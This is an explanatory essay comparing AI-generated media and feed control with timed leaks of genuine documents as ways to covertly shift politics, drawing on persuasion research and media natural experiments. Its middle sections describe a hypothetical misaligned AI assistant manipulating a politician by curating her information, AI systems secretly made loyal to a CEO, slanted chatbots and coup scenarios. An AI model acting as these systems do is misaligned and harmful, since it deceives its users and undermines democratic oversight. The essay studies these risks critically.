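# Controlling what a population sees through AI-generated media, compared with leaking information at chosen moments

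## What are the two strategies, and how is influence measured?

People who want to covertly change the direction of a country's politics have two broad options. They can use AI to make convincing media in bulk and arrange for the right people to see it, or they can obtain true, damaging information and release it when it will hurt most. Both strategies predate AI, but AI has made the first far cheaper, and people now disagree about which gives more power. Some think that whoever generates the media and decides who sees it could covertly steer a country. Others think that releasing a genuine document in the right week achieves more for less money.

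Suppose Dana Orlow leads an election for governor by two points. A wealthy opponent using the first strategy, controlling what voters see, pays a firm to run four thousand social media accounts with AI-written posts. The firm also circulates a video in which Orlow appears to promise to close rural hospitals, which she never did. A platform owner who shares the opponent's politics shows the video to more people and Orlow's denial to fewer. An opponent using the second strategy, a timed leak, has a real email in which Orlow tells a property developer that a zoning decision will go his way. The opponent holds the email from March until nine days before the vote, then gives it to a newspaper.

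The first opponent is attempting **information control**, which means deciding what a population sees by producing, promoting, burying or blocking content. This doesn't require AI, since a minister who controls the evening news does the same thing. The opponent's posts and video are **synthetic media**, meaning images, audio, video or text that AI has generated or altered. The video is also a **deepfake**, which is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't. Because he organises all this while hiding his role, he is running an **influence operation**. The second opponent is using a **timed leak**, the release of genuine private information, selected and scheduled for political effect. If she got the email by having someone break into Orlow's computer, it is a **hack-and-leak**. The categories overlap, since a leaker who hides behind a fake website is also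 running an influence operation.

### Persuading, deceiving and suppressing

Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, review research on persuasion by language models and define four nested terms. Influence is any change one party causes in another's beliefs or behaviour. Persuasion is influence that works through a person's own thinking and that the person could in principle resist. Manipulation is covert persuasion that exploits weaknesses in how people decide, and deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, limit persuasion to messages, which excludes bribes and threats.

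Unlike the hospital video, the email does not appear to deceive voters, because those who read it come to believe something true. But Jones and Bergen concede that the line between honest and manipulative persuasion blurs when someone uses facts selectively, and a timed leak is inherently selective. If the leaker holds forty emails and Orlow turns developers away in thirty-nine of them, publishing only the fortieth gives voters a false picture of Orlow, even though the email is genuine.

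Plain suppression sends no message. When the platform owner suppresses Orlow's denial, readers never see the post, so they have nothing to doubt. The damage equals the effect the denial would have had on them, so researchers can study suppression with the tools they use for messages, by estimating the effect that was lost.

### From content to outcome

Both strategies work only if someone makes the content, people see it, some of them believe it, some act on it, and enough of them act to change an outcome. Most of the excitement about AI concerns the first step, making the content, which was seldom the bottleneck.

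Getting people to see AI-generated media is harder than producing it. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) borrow the political scientist John Zaller's idea that voters must receive a message before they can accept or reject it, and note that most research on AI persuasion tests only the second step. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms offering people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advertisement, 73 exchanged at least two messages with the bot, fewer than 1%. This is a harsh test, because starting a conversation takes more effort than letting a video play, but it suggests that campaigns can't assume their content will find an audience.

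Changes in belief also do not always match changes in action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions, then recorded what people thought of the petition and whether they signed it under their own name. In the second of two experiments, a persuasive conversation raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. Packing the conversation with facts changed opinions most but raised signing least, by 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for the most effective approach. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who had.

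That comparison rests on fifteen experimental conditions in one study and eight in the other, too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and signing takes little effort. But the finding fits an old distinction in campaigning between changing minds and mobilising supporters. For Orlow, this means the email could lose her the election without turning any admirers against her, if enough lukewarm supporters stay at home.

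Whether an outcome changes depends on how close it was. If Orlow leads by two points, she ties if one voter in a hundred switches to her rival, because each switch takes a vote from her and adds one to him. If her voters only stay home, a tie takes about two in a hundred. A leak or a fake can also affect outcomes other than elections. It can force a resignation, bring crowds onto the street, or sway a decision by a small elite, as when a prosecutor opens a case or a party drops its candidate.

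**Reach** is the share of the relevant population that sees a message. For a resignation, that population may be thirty party officials, and a newspaper story that a tenth of voters notice can reach all thirty the same morning. So a message can fail with the public and still end a career, and a tool that measures only votes won't detect that effect.

### The persuasion rate

To compare a television channel with a leaflet or a deepfake, researchers need a common unit. The usual one is the **persuasion rate**: the share of people who change their behaviour because of a message, among those who saw it and were not already on its side. DellaVigna and Kaplan, in *The Fox News Effect*, introduced it to study the arrival of a cable news channel in American towns. In simplified form:

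f = (vote-share difference ÷ exposure difference) × 1 ÷ (share not already on the sender's side)

Suppose a fifth of voters see the hospital video in one group of towns in Orlow's state, and nobody sees it in a similar group. Her rival wins 46% of the vote in the first group and 45% in the second. A 1-point gain from 20 points of exposure means he gained five votes for every hundred voters who saw the video. Forty-five of those hundred would have voted for him anyway, so the video won over five of the remaining 55, or about 9%.

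The last step removes what Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, call preaching to the converted, and it can change the result a great deal. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give the example of a mailing that raises turnout by one percentage point. If only 10% of the target group received it and 80% of the group would have voted regardless, the persuasion rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50%. A small overall effect can therefore come from a weak message or from a strong one that few people saw or needed. Jun and Lee want to separate these explanations because the remedies differ (writing a better message or finding a better audience).

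Another measure of influence is the share of a candidate's votes that an operation caused, which Jun and Lee call the backward rate. If a hundred voters see the video and 50 of them vote for the rival, but 45 of those would have done so anyway, the video caused the other 5 votes, or 10% of his support among viewers. The backward rate is closer to what people want to know after an election, which is how much of the result an operation caused.

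The formula can also forecast an operation's effect: votes gained = reach × share not already on side × persuasion rate. Here that is 0.20 × 0.55 × 0.09, or about one point. Anyone who claims that an operation swung an election by three points is implicitly assuming values for these three numbers, and can be asked what they are.

The rate assumes that nobody moves the other way, which is doubtful for fakes, since a voter who spots the forgery may rally to Orlow. The formula then mixes her gains with her losses. It also uses the political make-up of the whole population, though the people who see a message may be quite different from everyone else. Jun and Lee (2018), in *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, show that the common version of the formula need not equal the true persuasion rate of any group and can even exceed 100%. For example, suppose a channel reaches an extra 15% of voters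 and shifts the vote by 10 points in a place where half the voters were already on side. The formula gives 0.10 ÷ 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 133%, because it assumes that half of the new viewers were already on side, when most of them were not.

Exposure is also hard to measure. DellaVigna and Kaplan had two measures of who watched the channel, and their persuasion rate differed by a factor of more than three depending on which they used. DellaVigna and Gentzkow warn that the rate varies with the quality of the message and the audience's prior beliefs. A rate from one election is therefore a rough guide to the next, precise enough to distinguish 1% from 10% but not much finer differences.

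### Decay

The formula doesn't account for when people saw the message. **Decay** is the loss of a message's effect between the day someone sees it and the day it matters, and it is often large.

In January 2006, Rick Perry's campaign for re-election as governor of Texas let researchers randomly choose when its advertising would start in 18 media markets. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomised trials, Perry's standing was 4.73 points higher in the weeks when the television ads ran. One week later the effect was −0.17 points, effectively zero. The ads cost less than five dollars a vote based on their effect while they ran, but the election was two months away.

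Those ads appealed to Texan pride and had little content, and the effects of messages with more content seem to last longer. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) found that the effect of a short partisan article or clip could persist for up to a week, and it cites earlier work in which effects halved over ten days and then held steady for as long as a month. The effects of conversations with AI also fade but partly last. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect survived a month. Chen and colleagues found that a conversation or a video raised support for one immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and by about 5 points a month or so later. On their finer-grained scale of agreement, more than half of the chatbot's effect survived, so the measured rate of decay depends on the scale used.

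If 40% of a message's effect survives a month, sending it on the eve of the poll wins two and a half times as many votes as sending it to the same audience a month earlier. Any comparison of the two strategies has to account for this difference, which favors whoever chooses when the message goes out.

An operation that runs for months might offset decay through repetition, but the evidence for this is thin. Baum and colleagues calculated that an experiment able to detect effects building up over several exposures would need an unrealistic number of participants. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) tested long exposure in a field experiment, using a chatbot with a hidden persuasion prompt to push people against their existing view of universal basic income. After eight weeks it had moved them by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point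 scale, with no clear growth from week to week. A single open conversation moved people about ten times as far. The experiment covered one topic and one chatbot, so it doesn't settle what a feed full of synthetic video would do, but it weakens the idea that small hidden nudges add up by themselves.

### What counts as evidence

After a leak or a fake, journalists usually compare polls from before and after. This is weak evidence that the event caused a change, because other things happen in the same week and a candidate who was already losing support will keep losing it. Less obviously, the event also changes who answers the pollster.

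Suppose a poll reaches 500 Orlow supporters and 500 supporters of her rival. The email comes out, and 50 of her supporters, embarrassed, don't pick up the phone. The next poll has her at 450 out of 950, or 47.4%. She has dropped from a tie to more than five points behind, though nobody has changed their mind. In *The Mythical Swing Voter*, Gelman, Goel and colleagues found this pattern in the 2012 US presidential race, where campaign events changed who answered surveys more than they changed how people meant to vote. The published version calls the result "phantom swings". The work drew on a large panel survey conducted through the Xbox games console. According to *Don't believe the bounce* (2016), fewer than 2% of respondents in that survey changed their preference in the final month, and changes in who responded could explain two-thirds of the apparent swings.

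Randomised experiments avoid this. If a coin toss decides who sees the message, the two groups are alike on average in everything else, so a later difference between them can be attributed to the message. The next best method is a natural experiment, in which an accident unrelated to politics decides who is exposed, such as which towns' cable companies happened to carry a channel first. Careful researchers run placebo checks to test whether the accident really was unrelated to politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan, for example, found that towns that later got the channel had not already been drifting rightwards before it existed.

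Experiments tend to overstate influence because participants have to look at the material. Chen and colleagues asked twelve academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect measured in a survey experiment would remain in the real world, for video advertisements that viewers cannot skip. The median answer was 14%, with answers ranging from 1% to 60%. Using that median, a deepfake that shifts opinion by ten points in a laboratory might shift it by 1.4 points among people who see it online, but the wide range shows that even specialists know little about the size of this reduction.

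Fabricated media are easier to test than leaks. Researchers can show volunteers a synthetic video and measure its effect, and they have run many controlled experiments of this kind, though the results probably overstate the effect. They can't randomly choose which half of a country learns about a candidate's real emails, so the evidence on leaks comes mostly from a few famous cases and the polls around them, which include apparent swings that don't reflect real changes in opinion.

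## How could someone use AI to control what a population sees?

Most experiments on synthetic media test one message on one audience. People who fear AI-run information control worry about a single actor who produces thousands of messages, tailors them to their readers, decides how far they spread, hides the replies and learns from the results. No publicly known operation has done all of this to a whole country, so the case for the danger rests on arguments and scenarios.

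### How the parts work together

Orlow's opponent needs posts for four thousand accounts. Ten years ago he would have needed an office full of writers, plus more for every language that voters in the state speak, but a language model now does that work. *Generative Propaganda* (2025), which covers India and Taiwan, found that AI helped propagandists less through outright deception than by moving messages between languages and formats and getting them past moderators and detection software. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risk, while people defending Taiwan against propaganda saw deception as one part of a wider effort to distort how common certain views appear to be. Posting from many accounts serves that aim, because a voter who reads the same complaint about Orlow from forty accounts may conclude that the whole county has turned against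 her, even if he believes none of the posts.

Unlike a leaflet, which has to suit everyone who gets it, a chatbot can talk to a nurse about the hospitals and to a farmer about water rights, and it can answer their objections. According to *Risks from AI persuasion*, however, there are no clear examples of an easy, scalable way to influence people, and evolution gives us little reason to expect that a short exchange with an untrusted stranger will change what someone does. The same essay also points out that older methods lacked personal time with each person. Friends and partners probably shape people's views far more than advertisements do, and AI could act as something like a friend to a million people, which no earlier campaign could do. There is now little doubt about AI's skill at written conversation, since Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports four experiments in which AI systems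 reliably out-persuaded expert humans. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* describes the use of such methods at scale as "already nearly possible", and predicts that the effective messages will look like policy arguments full of evidence, with little open appeal to emotion.

Someone then has to get the messages in front of voters. An outsider needs accounts that like and share one another's posts until the **feed ranking** (the automatic choice of which posts a user sees and in what order) promotes them. The platform's owner can change the ranking directly, without fake accounts and perhaps without fake content, because thousands of genuine posts about Orlow will always include some hostile ones to promote. If all the posts are genuine, investigators looking for a forgery would find nothing. AI assistants that summarise news, email and documents give whoever controls them similar power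 over what people see, through a more private channel.

Hiding rival information used to take a lot of labour because people had to read each post before removing it. A language model can read them all. Its operator can push Orlow's denial so far down the feed that few people scroll to it, or shrink it to half a line in a summary. This makes the other methods more effective, since the hospital video is most persuasive to people who never learn that Orlow denied it.

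People probably worry most about the feedback. A party in 1950 learned whether its propaganda worked from polls and election results, which arrived late and also reflected everything else that had happened. A platform records within seconds whether a user watched to the end. If each round of testing made the hospital video a tenth more persuasive, seven rounds would raise the persuasion rate from 9% to about 17.5%, and the rival's gain with the same audience would rise from about one point to almost two. Real improvements would level off at some point. Much of the time, testing would also optimize for the wrong thing, because a platform can measure clicks but not votes.

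### Who could hold which part

The firm that Orlow's opponent hired can write and tailor posts, and it can try to manipulate a platform's ranking. It owns no channel, so it can't keep anything out of view, and it learns only what an ordinary user can see. A platform owner controls the ranking and the data on how people respond, and can rent a language model to write and tailor posts.

A government may also run broadcasters and order platforms to take posts down, though in a democracy courts and a hostile press limit this. Even dictators have always depended on other people, any of whom can refuse an order or tell a journalist about it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research group Forethought, centres on this dependence. It argues that AI systems loyal to one leader could replace those people and would make surveillance, censorship and propaganda much easier.

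An insider at an AI company could influence voters without posting anything, because voters come to the chatbot with their own questions. *AI company insiders can bias models for election* argues that a company captured by a politician, or a powerful group inside the company, could use current models to release a chatbot that slants its answers. It argues that this could tip an American presidential race, where the margin in battleground states is often under three points. People tend to ask about things they have no firm opinion on yet. Nobody else sees the conversation, and people who use the chatbot to write articles pass the slant on to their readers. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the estimate comes from experiments that measured agreement with a political statement on a hundred-point scale, and the author concedes that nobody knows how much movement on one issue changes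 a person's vote.

The last candidate is a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical one that works as a politician's assistant and tries to turn her against her longest-serving adviser. The assistant raises a concern. Her chief of staff happens to mention that the adviser has been absent a lot. A think-tank report, written with AI help, shows that his advice has been poor, and her inbox fills with emails, some real and some synthetic, demanding what he told her to ignore. When she asks for his side of the case, the assistant gives her the weakest version. She has good reason to trust the assistant, because the last time she overruled it, her state spent $40 million on emergency repairs.

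The assistant in this story persuades the politician by having been right before and by choosing what the politician reads, so it needs no brilliant speeches and hardly needs to lie. The author responds to three objections. The first is that governments will adopt AI too slowly, and the author replies that the Pentagon announced in January 2026 that it would put the chatbot Grok on its networks. The second is that people are stubborn, and the author replies that a politician who distrusts a very capable adviser will fall behind one who doesn't. The third is that the truth will come out anyway, and the author replies that tobacco executives insisted for years that smoking was safe.

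Ministers have always relied on experts with their own agendas, such as officials who exaggerate the threats in their field, and democracies have arguably coped. An AI assistant would be a different kind of problem if it also summarised the minister's reading and drafted her colleagues' memos, because she would have no independent source to check it against. The danger depends largely on whether one system comes to handle the information that passes between a decision-maker and everyone else.

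### Two stories about taking over a country

Forethought's April 2025 report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as strategy, persuasion and hacking, which is far beyond the systems available at the time. In one of its scenarios, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a government agency and keeps the strongest systems for himself. His party wins landslides with perfectly pitched messages and targeted influence campaigns. He then relies mostly on the powers of his office to prosecute opponents selectively, stage a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power, claim emergency powers and finally dissolve the legislature.

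The report also describes a case in which coup plotters would need to reach a few thousand people at most. Coups often succeed because they look inevitable, so officers who might have resisted decide there is no point. If most of an army's officers take advice from the same AI system, whoever controls it could use it to tell each of them that the coup already has broad support.

The other story is *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Kastner (2025) wrote with the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The head of OpenBrain, a fictional company, secretly has its AI systems trained to be loyal to him. By late 2028 almost every ambitious person takes advice from them. The systems write better speeches for him than for anyone else and occasionally sabotage his rivals at important moments. They also run the ranking on most social media sites, or write the code for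 it, and slightly boost favourable stories about him. An ally wins the 2028 presidential election and makes him a special adviser. He replaces the other advisers one by one, until the president is only a figurehead for him.

Manipulated feeds are only one of several causes in this story. The AI systems have also persuaded the government to shut down competing AI projects, and they are producing an economic boom that their owner can take credit for. So even if the ending is plausible, slanted feeds alone might not be enough to bring it about.

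Kastner assumes that developers can give AI systems the goals they want, that nobody can reliably check what those goals are, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, provided that AI does not take over first. They admit that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can check an AI system's goals, its owner can't either, and a system secretly using him would look the same from outside as one that served him.

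### Doubts about the whole idea

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* opens with an objection from a friend of the author, who says power is something like an efficient market. When a share is underpriced, buyers notice and the bargain disappears. Similarly, when someone finds a new trick for gaining influence, rivals copy it and the public grows wary. An attacker can break into a computer in seconds, but a society notices strange things happening and reacts.

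One argument is that because people such as Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon have taken over countries, a more capable AI could pick several ambitious people, back all of them, and give more support to whichever ones made progress. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him his chance, and an AI could also wait for an opportunity. Another part of the argument is that some people have already wrecked their lives under the influence of existing chatbots.

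This shows that societies sometimes fail to push back. It doesn't show that anyone can make them fail on purpose, since for each Lenin there were many others who tried, failed and were forgotten, as the author partly grants. Backing many candidates helps only if the failures don't expose the backer. These men also took power through parties, open agitation and, eventually, armed force, so we can learn little from their careers about what secretly adjusting what people read could do.

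Other sceptics think the spread of falsehoods was never limited by their supply. People have limited attention and spend it on sources they already trust or enjoy. Those who want stories about crooked elections can already find plenty, and extra copies mostly reach the same readers. A newcomer also has to build a reputation while competitors try to destroy it. This is a serious problem for the firm running four thousand accounts, but much less of one for a platform owner or the maker of a popular assistant, who already has the audience. Governments and large companies will also tend to have better AI than fringe groups do. That makes fringe groups less likely to win by flooding people with lies, but it ought to make people more nervous about what the powerful might suppress.

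A more specific doubt is whether Kastner's mechanism could put someone in power. For years a Chinese company controlled what TikTok showed to Americans, and it's hard to believe that it could have put a candidate friendly to Beijing in the White House by adjusting the feed. This doubt is strong for someone far from power, but weak for someone already close to it, as the head of the world's leading AI company would be. Suppose, generously, that subtle slanting multiplies a person's odds of ending up in control of the country by ten. Someone who started with one chance in a thousand would then have about one in a hundred, but someone who started with one in ten would have slightly better than an even chance.

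A slight tilt in what people see may go unnoticed for years, but it may also achieve very little. A heavier tilt may win votes, but the losing side has a strong reason to look for it, and the operator then has to discredit the people who found it, which is harder to hide. People who expect AI to develop extreme political skill can answer that a good enough system would find small nudges with large effects, but no existing system has shown that it can.

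### The case for a leak instead

Someone could accept everything in Kastner's scenario and still think leaking a real email is a more efficient way to gain power. The email already exists, so nobody has to invent it. If it is newsworthy, journalists distribute it free, including to people who would never click on an anonymous post. The target can say it was taken out of context but can't honestly call it false, and whoever holds it can release it so close to the election that voters have no time to forget it. Suppose newspapers and television carry the Orlow email to 60% of voters, while the hospital video reached 20%. The email then has to persuade only 3% of the voters it reaches to change as many minds as the video did at 9%.

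Leaks can also make a particular person leave a particular job, which nudging can't easily do. In a footnote to Kastner's scenario, the chief executive becomes president in the middle of a term, as Gerald Ford did in 1974. The vice president first resigns over a scandal "found or fabricated" by the AI. The president then nominates the chief executive as vice president, and afterwards loses office. The AI system in the story needs a scandal to create the vacancy, even though it controls the nation's feeds.

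Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the two strategies, so the published support comes from work on related questions. Hwang, in a 2020 report for a research centre at Georgetown University, asked why a disinformation campaign would choose deepfakes when cruder fakes sometimes work equally well. RAND's *Deepfakes Aren't the Disinformation Threat They're Made Out to Be* (2023) similarly argued that conventional media were often a simpler choice for people spreading disinformation, given the effort and cost of a good deepfake. Both compare one kind of deception with another, and the cost argument is weaker now that generating media is cheap. Still, if a crude fake can work as well as a sophisticated one, the quality of the forgery probably doesn't decide the outcome, and leaking a genuine document requires no forgery.

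*The Simulation of Scandal* (2020) comes closest to making a case for leaks themselves. It treats the 2016 Russian operation against the Democratic National Committee as the model of a successful hack-and-leak. By success it means that the documents were obtained and released, which doesn't show that they changed votes. It also describes four later or similar operations in American politics, publicly attributed to the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Saudi Arabia. It warns that hacking is a "double-edged sword", because people who discover the break-in may talk about that and forget what the documents contained.

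Leakers also need a real secret, which Orlow may not have, and they depend on channels that belong to other people. If the owner of the biggest platform is on Orlow's side, he can bury the email as easily as an owner who sided with an opponent could bury her denial. A leak looks easy and powerful where the press is free and platforms compete, but it may never reach people if somebody already controls what they see.

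### What evidence could settle

The argument for AI-run information control depends on four premises that researchers can test. Two of them, reach and persuasion, are terms in the formula for votes gained. Suppose a platform owner reached every voter in Orlow's state, and 55% of them were not already on the rival's side. At a persuasion rate of 9%, the rival would gain about five points, enough to overturn most close races. At 1%, he would gain about half a point, even with total control of what people saw. How worrying this use of AI is therefore depends heavily on which rate is closer to the truth.

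Secrecy is harder to study because nobody can count the operations that stayed hidden. Researchers can still examine how investigators found the exposed ones and how much those had achieved by then. If operations with small audiences survive for years while those with large followings tend to be exposed quickly, a covert campaign big enough to change a country's politics will be difficult to sustain.

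The fourth premise is that no one with comparable means is working against the effort. Kastner assumes one dominant company, and Forethought says that if everyone had the same capabilities, a small group would still struggle to take over a country because others could keep it in check. The essay on persuasive misaligned AIs is less confident, because rival systems might expose each other's lies, but they might also collude or leave their users too confused to trust either. Older media can provide evidence, since countries have had both broadcasting monopolies and many competing newspapers. In Orlow's race, if her party hires a similar firm, uses the same language models and gets her denial onto the same screens, her opponent gains only from what his campaign does better than hers.

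## How far has control of the press and television moved politics?

The best evidence on slanted media comes from natural experiments, in which the timing of a cable contract or the reach of a transmitter determined who could receive a channel. Unlike most experiments on synthetic media, these studies measure effects on real elections. Their settings range from American towns with many cable channels to countries where the government controlled nearly all the news, so comparing them can show how much influence a monopoly adds.

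### Fox News in a crowded market

Fox News started in October 1996 and had to persuade cable companies one at a time to carry it. Nine towns in ten had only one cable company, with room for a limited number of channels, so neighbouring towns got Fox in different years for reasons that mostly had little to do with politics. DellaVigna and Kaplan used this to compare 9,256 towns. Between the presidential elections of 1996 and 2000, the Republican share of the vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 points more in towns that had the channel by 2000 than in towns that didn't. That came to about 200,000 votes nationwide. It was a small part of the 3.5-point swing to the Republicans over those four years, but George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida, where his margin was 537 votes.

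The study estimated a persuasion rate of 3% to 8% when it counted anyone who recalled watching in the past week as a viewer, and 11% to 28% when it counted only people whose viewing diaries showed a full half-hour. The Republican gain was smaller in towns with more cable channels. It did not shrink between 2000 and 2004, presumably because a channel is on the air every day, whereas the effect of the Texas television ads vanished in a week. Republicans also gained 0.7 points in Senate races, most of which Fox did not cover directly, so viewers seem to have moved towards the party in general.

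These numbers have only partly held up. An earlier draft of the study had found no effect. Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used more accurate records and found that nearly 40% of the places that the original study counted as lacking Fox in 2000 already had it. Correcting this cut the gain to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. Counting Fox towns as towns without Fox should have made the effect look smaller, so something else probably inflated the first estimate. Jun and Lee reanalysed the original data and concluded that the persuasion rate for the whole population could be anywhere from 1% to 99%. For people who would watch Fox only if their cable company carried it, the rate was at least 12% or at least 37%, depending on the statistical specification. So Fox probably did win votes, but the data provide almost no evidence of how it would have affected people who did not want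 to watch it.

Within a few years nearly every cable customer could get Fox, so researchers could no longer compare towns with and without it. Martin and Yurukoglu used its channel number instead. People watch a channel more at number 25 than at 65, and cable companies often assigned numbers in the order channels arrived. As a check, the two researchers found that satellite customers, who all had the same national line-up, did not watch more Fox where its local cable number was low. Among viewers whom a low number led to watch an extra 2.5 minutes of Fox a week, the Republican vote share rose by 0.3 percentage points. The same test found roughly no effect for MSNBC, a competitor that later moved to the left.

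They then modelled how viewing and opinion feed each other over several years, and estimated what would have happened without Fox on cable. The Republican vote share would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 lower in 2004 and 6.34 lower in 2008. The effect grew because the audience roughly doubled and the coverage moved to the right. The estimate for 2000 fits the town comparisons, but the one for 2008 is hard to believe. Barack Obama won that year by about seven points, and taking another 6.34 points from his opponent would have made his margin about twenty, larger than any since 1972. The direction of the effect has better support than its size. Ash, Galletta and colleagues (2024), in *From viewers to voters*, found that Fox moved Americans' ideology and party identity to the right between 2000 and 2020 and helped Republican candidates at several levels of government.

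In the same model, if one owner had controlled CNN, Fox and MSNBC and set their slant purely to win votes, the Republican vote share by 2008 would have been more than 25 points higher with an owner working for the Republicans than with one working for the Democrats. Martin and Yurukoglu call this a worst case, because extreme coverage drives away moderate viewers and channels depend on advertising and subscriptions. Whatever makes the 2008 estimate look too large also affects this figure. But even a quarter of it would have reversed most recent presidential elections. The profit motive does not always restrain owners, since Fox's actual coverage was well to the right of what would have drawn the most viewers and close to what would have won the most votes.

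Fox may have had more power within the Republican Party than over the contest between the parties. Li and Martin (2025), in *Media and Intraparty Ideological Movements*, used channel numbers to study the Tea Party, a conservative movement that challenged the Republican leadership from 2009. Exposure to Fox did not noticeably increase attendance at the movement's rallies in April 2009. In the 2010 cycle, it raised donations to Tea Party candidates and their share of the primary vote, mainly among already committed Republicans. Primary voters have less to go on because all the candidates carry the same party label. A persuasion rate for the general election would not capture this effect, because it leaves out people already on the party's side. For someone who wants to change a country's direction quietly, choosing a party's candidates may be easier than changing which party wins.

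### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

In September 2020 the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla ran a more direct experiment with Fox viewers. According to Fortune (2022), they recruited 763 people who typically watched about 14 hours of the channel a week. They offered more than 300 of them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead for a month, and quizzed them regularly on what they had seen. These viewers averaged nearly six hours of CNN a week, Columbia Journalism Review (2022) reports, which works out to almost $90 a week per person.

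The viewers who switched learned new facts and their attitudes became more moderate, according to a summary titled *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The Journal of Politics published the study in 2025. Broockman and Kalla attribute much of this to what they call partisan coverage filtering, which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, explains as networks choosing what to report by whether it helps their side. On this account, a Fox viewer may never have heard the things that would have bothered him, even if he believes nothing false.

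Broockman told The College Fix that once the payments stopped, the participants went back to Fox and to their old views. So the filtering works even though viewers are free to watch CNN. PolitiFact reports his explanation that partisan media are powerful partly because their viewers don't want the alternatives. The experiment can't separate the effect of more CNN from the effect of less Fox, and it ran shortly before a presidential election, which is an unusual time. Still, it is the clearest evidence that a rival source has little effect on people who won't watch it.

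### One independent channel in Russia

Before Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, only one national television channel, NTV, was independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it, and access was largely a matter of chance once researchers allowed for measurable differences between places. Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011), in *Media and Political Persuasion*, found that NTV cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 and lowered turnout by 3.8. These effects are more than ten times as large as the effect Fox News had in the 2000 US election.

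Most of the gap between NTV's effect and Fox's may come from the size of the audience rather than from NTV being more persuasive. In the survey sample that Enikolopov and colleagues describe, 73% of people could get NTV and 61% watched it. If nobody watched without a signal, about 84% of those who could watch did. The opposition's gain of 6.3 points then works out to seven or eight votes for every hundred viewers. On DellaVigna and Kaplan's broader audience measure, Fox won between three and eight votes for every hundred viewers it gained through cable, but joining a town's cable system added only about 9 to 13 people in every hundred to its audience. The calculation is rough, since the two surveys define watching differently, but it suggests that NTV was powerful mainly because Russians who wanted independent television news had no other channel to watch.

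In a 2009 version of the paper, Enikolopov and colleagues also report that NTV had less effect on people who knew more about politics or used other sources of political news, and more effect on retired people, who watch much more television than people with jobs. NTV viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition than non-viewers who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier, so the result does not just reflect opposition supporters choosing an opposition channel.

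Studies of independent media under authoritarian governments are still scarce and their results are mixed, partly because these governments usually shut down the outlets researchers would want to study. In Russia, the state gas company took over the independent television channel NTV in 2001.

### German radio before and after 1933

Control of German radio changed hands while the areas with good and bad reception stayed much the same, so researchers can compare the same medium under opposite management. In an early version of their paper, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that access to radio significantly reduced the Nazi vote between 1930 and 1933, when its political news had an anti-Nazi slant, and that the Nazis undid the whole effect within a month of seizing control of it. The violence and arrests around the March 1933 election would explain this reversal only if they happened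 to vary with radio reception.

A month is very fast. Nazi broadcasts may have been unusually persuasive, or the old broadcasts may have worked only while they continued, in which case much of what a new monopolist gains comes from silencing the other side. The second explanation fits the evidence that the effects of most political messages fade quickly. It would mean that someone who takes over a dominant channel benefits even before anyone believes the new propaganda.

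The monopoly also had limits. In *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015) found that radio helped the Nazis enrol party members while they consolidated the dictatorship, and later incited ordinary citizens to commit antisemitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. The propaganda worked best in places with a long history of antisemitism. Where antisemitism had historically been low, it had the opposite effect, which the average conceals. So even a regime that controlled the national broadcaster mostly intensified prejudices its listeners already held.

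### Free access that few people used

A government can own every station at home and still worry about news from abroad. In *The Impact of Media Censorship* (2019), Chen and Yang gave a random group of Beijing university students free tools to get past China's internet censorship, and tracked what they read and thought for 18 months between 2015 and 2017. Free access alone did not lead the students to look for politically sensitive information.

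Some of the students were also temporarily encouraged to visit blocked Western news sites. They kept reading after the encouragement ended, and their knowledge, beliefs and attitudes underwent substantial, lasting changes. According to the American Economic Association, they became more pessimistic about the economy, more sceptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving China. Yang concluded that censorship depends on demand as well as supply, and that "we need to tell people where to look."

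The students passed little of what they learned on to others. Chen and Yang put the weak demand and limited spread into a simple model and calculated that China's censorship could survive even if many citizens gained uncensored access. The students were all in one city, and they may be more curious than most people and more careful about what they tell a researcher. The experiment also covered what they believed and planned, and did not show that any of them acted politically.

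### Friction and flooding

The political scientist Margaret Roberts offers an explanation for why so few people look. According to the New Books Network's summary, her book *Censored* divides censorship into three kinds. Fear means threatening to punish people who spread or read something. Friction means making information take more time or money to reach, and flooding means publishing other material to distract people, confuse them or dilute what they would have read.

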